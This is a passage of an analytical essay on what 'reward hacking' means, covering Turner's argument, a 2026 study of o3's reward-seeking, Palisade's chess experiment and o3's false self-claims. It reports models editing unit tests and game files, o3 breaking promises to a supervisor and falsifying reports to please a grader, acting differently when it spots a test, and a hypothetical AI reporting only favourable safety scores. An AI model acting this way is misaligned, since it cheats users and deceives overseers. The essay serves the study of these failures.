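Only the last reading contradicts his essay. The model that OpenAI saw reasoning about "final reward" could fit any of the four.

Some critics think that Turner drew the wrong lesson. One compared his position to telling biologists that evolution doesn't optimise for genetic fitness because people don't pursue it. Evolution selects for fitness even though people mostly don't pursue it, and a training procedure can likewise optimise reward even if the trained model is indifferent to it. "Optimisation target" is therefore ambiguous too, since it can mean what the training procedure optimises or what the model pursues. The forum question *When is reward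 ever the optimization target* reports another objection, from the writer Gwern, that reward really is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. How literally a system pursues reward depends largely on the algorithm. One that searches for high-reward actions while it runs does so more literally than a language model whose weights were shaped by past rewards.

Turner now considers reward optimisation more likely than he did in 2022. He had argued that an agent would have to start seeking reward early in training, before it had a concept of reward. But a language model is trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning begins, so it may already have some thoughts about reward that reinforcement learning can strengthen. It may also have learned the stereotype that clever AI systems chase reward, and come to apply it to itself.

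As evidence that models still don't, Turner cites *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), in which Anthropic tried to lead Claude step by step towards modifying its own reward function. Turner counts 8 cases of this in 33,000 trials. The paper reports 45 in 32,768, or about one in 700. Tampering was therefore rare, even in a model that Anthropic had pushed towards it. The result is weaker evidence about whether the model was seeking reward, because a model can do that without touching the reward function, and Turner concedes that the experiment didn't test for this.

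### When the grader and the developer disagree

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), the study that Rogero summarised, tested o3 for reward-seeking. It calls a model reward-seeking to the extent that the model represents its grader (whatever scores or monitors its output) and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. The CoastRunners boat hacked its reward but wasn't reward-seeking by this definition, because it had no representation of a grader.

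A model that tries to satisfy the grader behaves just like one that tries to do what its developer intends, as long as the grader and the developer want the same thing. Højmark and colleagues therefore made models believe that the two disagreed. In one version, about 4,600 invented documents described an OpenAI grader that rewards list comprehensions, a compact way of building a list in Python. Another 4,600 described OpenAI's leaders insisting on ordinary loops. The researchers fine-tuned one copy of a model on these documents, and a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. If *R* is the share of programs that use comprehensions, the measure is

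Δ = logit *R*(grader wants comprehensions, leaders want loops) − logit *R*(grader wants loops, leaders want comprehensions),

where logit *p* = log(*p*/(1 − *p*)). A positive value means that the model sides with the grader.

The documents have to describe both preferences. In early trials that described only one party's preference, models assumed that the others wanted the same thing, so a model that wrote comprehensions might have been trying to please the user. The researchers also kept the preferences out of the prompt, because a capable model may recognise a prompt that states them as a test. In one example, GPT-5.5 recognised the test and submitted the code that the user would prefer.

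Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four versions of o3 saved during reinforcement learning for capabilities, before any safety training. They used three features of coding style and 14 sets of coding tasks. On average, later versions sided more with the grader when it was set against users, OpenAI's leaders or an invented EU law. The gap changed comparatively little when the documents set any two of these other parties against each other, which makes it less likely that the later versions were just better at absorbing documents. But the rise wasn't uniform, and the evidence for it was mixed on two of the four main sets of tasks.

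Another experiment tested honesty instead of coding style. To finish a programming task, an agent had to promise a supervisor never to use a certain file-editing tool, and then use it anyway. The late version of o3 broke its promise 87% of the time when the documents said that the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leaders wanted honesty. When the documents reversed these preferences, it broke its promise 9% of the time. The rates for an early version were 40% and 24%. In log-odds, the gap grew from about 0.7 in the early version to 4.2 in the late one. The pattern was similar in a task where the agent could falsify a regulatory report.

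The late version was already breaking its promise at about the 87% rate before the researchers fine-tuned it on any documents. Believing that the grader wanted honesty made the model much more honest, but believing that the grader wanted the task finished didn't make it noticeably less honest. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that the model's honesty depended on what it thought a grader wanted than evidence that such a belief can make an honest model dishonest.

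Højmark and colleagues also tested whether training on successful cheating makes a model more reward-seeking. They used two open models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had rewarded for passing unit tests. Both had learned to edit the test files. On short Python tasks, the grader's preference for comprehensions or loops shifted the original GPT-OSS 120B's choice between them by an average of 33 percentage points, and the test-editing version's by 86. For Kimi K2.5, the shift rose from 2 points to 15. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so these models had learned something broader than how to edit them.

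This weakens Turner's distinction between the two behaviours, because rewarding a model for gaming tests can apparently strengthen a general drive to please graders. But it doesn't show that the behaviours are the same. Højmark and colleagues themselves point out that a model could learn to skip difficult tests as a narrow habit, without any wider drive to please a grader.

The results also don't meet the conditions that Turner said would prove him wrong. He requires a model that gives up finishing the task to get reward, more than 70% of the time and in varied settings. Ordinary reinforcement learning must have produced this preference, and the model must try to influence the reward signal itself. In the promise experiment, the agent that satisfies the grader also finishes its task, so it doesn't have to choose between them. One transcript comes closer to Turner's conditions. The user asks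 for an odd number, but data in the prompt shows that a grader rewards even ones, and the late version of o3 ignores the user and aims for the grader's reward. Højmark and colleagues describe this transcript as cherry-picked. Across their tests designed to elicit such behaviour, o3's final action aimed at the grader in about 40% of cases.

These experiments used one training run, mostly short tasks, and versions of o3 that hadn't been through safety training, so they can't show how reward-seeking the released model was. Højmark and colleagues also cite an experiment in which Anthropic suppressed Claude Fable 5's internal representation of a grader, after which the model's behaviour changed and its training reward fell. This result is harder to attribute to loose use of the word "reward", but it doesn't show that the model valued reward for its own sake.

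"Reward-seeking" has become a loose term. Højmark and colleagues say they use it more broadly than earlier researchers, to include seeking approval from evaluation graders and from monitors of deployed models. They also say that a grader "rewards" a behaviour even when no training is taking place. Their definition doesn't distinguish a model that values approval in itself from one that wants approval to avoid being retrained.

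This last distinction matters because some people have found the label "reward seeker" reassuring. According to a researcher who examined o3's reasoning, a common first reaction was that the model only wanted reward in the current conversation, which seemed less worrying than a hidden long-term plan. The researcher disagreed, because o3's reasoning about what its testers wanted was so convoluted that it would support almost any interpretation. Someone else replied that a model with a long-term plan would be foolish to reveal itself by exploiting such an obvious loophole. The researcher countered that such a model might reasonably expect no serious consequences, since companies rarely delay a release or heavily retrain a model over this sort of misbehaviour. Neither argument can be settled from transcripts alone. A comment on *Confusion around the term reward hacking* gives a more general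 reason to take reward seekers seriously, which is that a model that fully understands its situation knows how it will be scored, so whenever it exploits a faulty reward, it is also knowingly cheating on a task.

### Reading a cause into the chess experiments

In *Demonstrating specification gaming in reasoning models* (2025), Palisade Research gave language models command-line access to a computer and told them to win against Stockfish, a very strong chess program. Some won by altering the file that recorded the position.

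*Confusion around the term reward hacking* objects to how the paper introduces this result. The paper explains specification gaming largely through systems that exploited a reward they were trained on. It then shows models cheating at a task set in a prompt, without training a model or analysing how one was trained. A reader could easily conclude that the experiment revealed a flaw in the models' training rewards. A footnote in the post softens this criticism by saying that the researchers did nothing wrong or unusual and never explicitly equated cheating at a prompted task with exploiting a training reward.

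The paper's use of the term is defensible, because Krakovna and colleagues define specification gaming in terms of the literal specification of an objective, and an instruction to win is a specification. The misunderstanding arises because the paper moves between the old examples and the new experiment without saying that the objective is now in the prompt. One sentence would have prevented it, like the footnote in which METR says that its evaluations give models no reward.

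Repetition can make even a careful guess seem like fact. Lipton and Steinhardt describe how this happened with batch normalisation, a popular technique for training neural networks. Its inventors said it worked by reducing "internal covariate shift", but never defined this precisely enough for anyone to check. A later paper nevertheless called it well known that internal covariate shift makes deep networks hard to train, and other research suggested the explanation was wrong. METR's guess that o3 learned to cheat from its rewards could also come to seem like fact, because readers can't tell from a headline saying that frontier models are reward hacking what METR observed and what it inferred.

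### Were the chess models hacking?

The chess paper also started an argument about the word "hacking". An online critic said most people expect a hacker to enter a system without permission, get round its security and gain an unfair advantage. The critic found none of this in the experiment, because the models had been given access to the files and told to look around, there was no security to defeat, and nobody had said the game was part of a tournament or a test of chess skill. A programmer who edits a game file to see how Stockfish behaves in a losing position isn't cheating. The critic argued that the models could reasonably have taken the task for a puzzle with an unconventional solution, and that the paper's wording had predictably led to headlines about AI cheating at chess.

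One defender of the word thought it was accurate, because a teacher who set a test with a trick solution of this kind would naturally say that some students had hacked it. The defender added that people will soon give agents similar prompts and similar access to their computers, whatever we call the result.

A Palisade researcher argued instead that the models know the rules of chess, and that rewriting the board breaks them. Given the same instructions, o1-preview and o3 altered the game but GPT-4o, o1 and two Claude Sonnet models never did, so the prompt can't be the whole explanation. Others in the discussion noted that o3 still cheated when the prompt no longer told it to look around. Similarly, at least one model rarely gamed most of the tests by Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues, who take this as a sign that the tests measure something about the models.

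Comparing models shows that they differ, but not how. Perhaps o3 knew it was breaking the rules and cared less about them than Claude did. Or it may have been more inclined to treat the task as a puzzle, or better at finding the solution. The researcher suggested asking the models how they understood the rules, and adding instructions not to cheat. These are sensible next steps, although METR found that o3's answers about whether its actions matched the user's intention varied from task to task.

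Everyone in the argument agreed on what the models had done to the file, but they disagreed about whether the user had forbidden it, and the prompt was too vague to settle the question. Calling the models' action "hacking" implies that the user had forbidden it. The same problem arises when a coding agent edits a failing test, since the edit may be cheating or may correct a mistake in the test. Readers can judge for themselves if they are told which file the agent changed and what instructions it had about that file.

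### False statements that gain nothing

Once people think of a model as a cheat, they may see a motive in everything odd it says. Users of o3 noticed that it made false claims about itself, such as that it owned a laptop or had made phone calls. When asked to read some documents, it might say it had spent a weekend on them. Some people called these claims lies and connected them with its gaming of tests.

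One commenter thought this explanation was wrong for claims like o3's that it had spent a weekend on a task it had just finished in 36 seconds. No user would believe that, and o3 would gain nothing if one did, since people prefer quick answers. But a person given the same task could say it truthfully. The commenter concluded that o3 was improvising plausible human conversation, as a model does after pretraining, when it has learned only to continue text. Claims such as having a laptop were less clear, because o3 might conceivably benefit if someone believed them. The commenter didn't excuse any of this, and called it open indifference to the truth.

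Another participant was surprised that people still defended o3 in this way. If another language model had graded o3's answers during reinforcement learning and given higher marks to those that claimed more effort, we would expect o3 to say it had spent the weekend reading. This participant also pointed to how openly o3 cheated on METR's tasks, and thought the simplest explanation was that cheating had been rewarded in training.

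The first commenter's argument counts against the idea that o3 is trying to deceive the user. But it doesn't rule out a habit learned from reward, because a grading model could have given a high score to a claim that no user would believe. The goblins in ChatGPT's answers show how a faulty reward model can teach a habit that is useless to everyone. However, nobody in the discussion had evidence that o3's graders scored such claims highly, and improvisation would produce the same sentences.

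OpenAI could compare the explanations by asking versions of o3 saved at different stages of training how long they had spent on a task. If the false claims were already common before reinforcement learning, improvisation would be the better explanation. If they became common during reinforcement learning, OpenAI could check whether answers containing them had received higher scores. Calling the claims "lies" or "reward hacking" before checking would make the check seem unnecessary.

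### Repairing the wrong thing

A developer who mistakes the cause may try the wrong fix. Closing the loophole in Qwen3-4B's training environment kept it from learning to cheat, but the model in case D has no reward to fix. If it writes trivial tests because its examples were full of them, the developer has to change the examples. Even honest examples can make the problem worse, as they did for GPT-4o-mini, apparently because of the reasoning they contained.

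A developer can also go wrong by ignoring the possibility that a model seeks reward. Developers usually respond to misbehaviour by adding training situations in which it scores badly. Højmark and colleagues warn that a reward-seeking model may respond by learning what graders want in those situations, and then behave well there while continuing to follow the grader everywhere else. For example, if o3 keeps its promises only when it expects a grader to check for honesty, more honesty tests might just teach it to expect such checks more often. An earlier study they cite offers some support, since safety training carried over less well to new situations when the model was more aware of its graders.

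The dangers a developer should worry about also depend on the cause. *Confusion around the term reward hacking* regards cheating on tasks as mostly a nuisance, with an important exception for AI systems that do safety research. Such a system might find a change that improves another model's safety scores, notice that the model has also become better at recognising tests, and report only the scores. The post argues that such subtle cheating is harder in work on making models more capable, where the easiest way to raise a score may be to really improve the model. If a faulty reward taught a system to cheat, the system may also have learned to misbehave more widely, as the model in Anthropic's experiment did. A faulty reward can also teach flattery or deception without teaching a model to cheat on tasks, so a developer who looks only for gamed tests would miss the problem.

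Lipton and Steinhardt advise researchers to ask whether they would rely on an explanation to make predictions or to get a system working. Researchers usually couldn't rely on "It's reward hacking" for either purpose when it is said about a deployed agent. "Training rewarded it for passing these tests, which it could edit" is more useful because researchers can predict from it that an agent trained with read-only tests will do better.

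### In defence of the loose term

People who use "reward hacking" broadly have some good arguments. Meanings change, and many researchers and companies now use the term for any cheating on a task. Introducing a new term also has drawbacks. Lipton and Steinhardt admit that once a field has adopted a misleading name, later papers confuse readers whether they keep it or replace it. Their example is "deconvolution", a word researchers borrowed from signal processing for a different operation in neural networks. One paper that tried to be clear ended up writing "upconvolution (deconvolution)". Papers that write "task gaming (reward hacking)" may be just as awkward for a while.

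A shared word also helps people find related work. *Confusion around the term reward hacking* explains that the two phenomena it describes share a name because in both, a model does well on a proxy and fails at what somebody wanted. Lipton and Steinhardt allow that a suitcase word can be useful when one idea unites its meanings. Højmark and colleagues found that models rewarded for editing tests became more sensitive to graders in general, and a researcher who thought the two were unrelated might not have looked for the connection. But the finding also depended on keeping the terms apart, because if reward hacking had meant reward seeking by definition, there would have been no connection to measure.

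How an agent was trained often makes no difference to its users. If it deletes a failing test, they are left with a broken program and a false impression that it works. They mainly need a quick way to warn others, and many people will recognise the phrase "reward hacking". But journalists and lawmakers also read such warnings, and they may take the words more literally. Lipton and Steinhardt mention a European Parliament report that considered what rules should apply if robots "become or are made self-aware", and they think researchers' own language was probably partly to blame. A warning such as "The agent deleted the failing test and said that the bug was fixed" is still short, and readers can understand it without knowing what a reward is.
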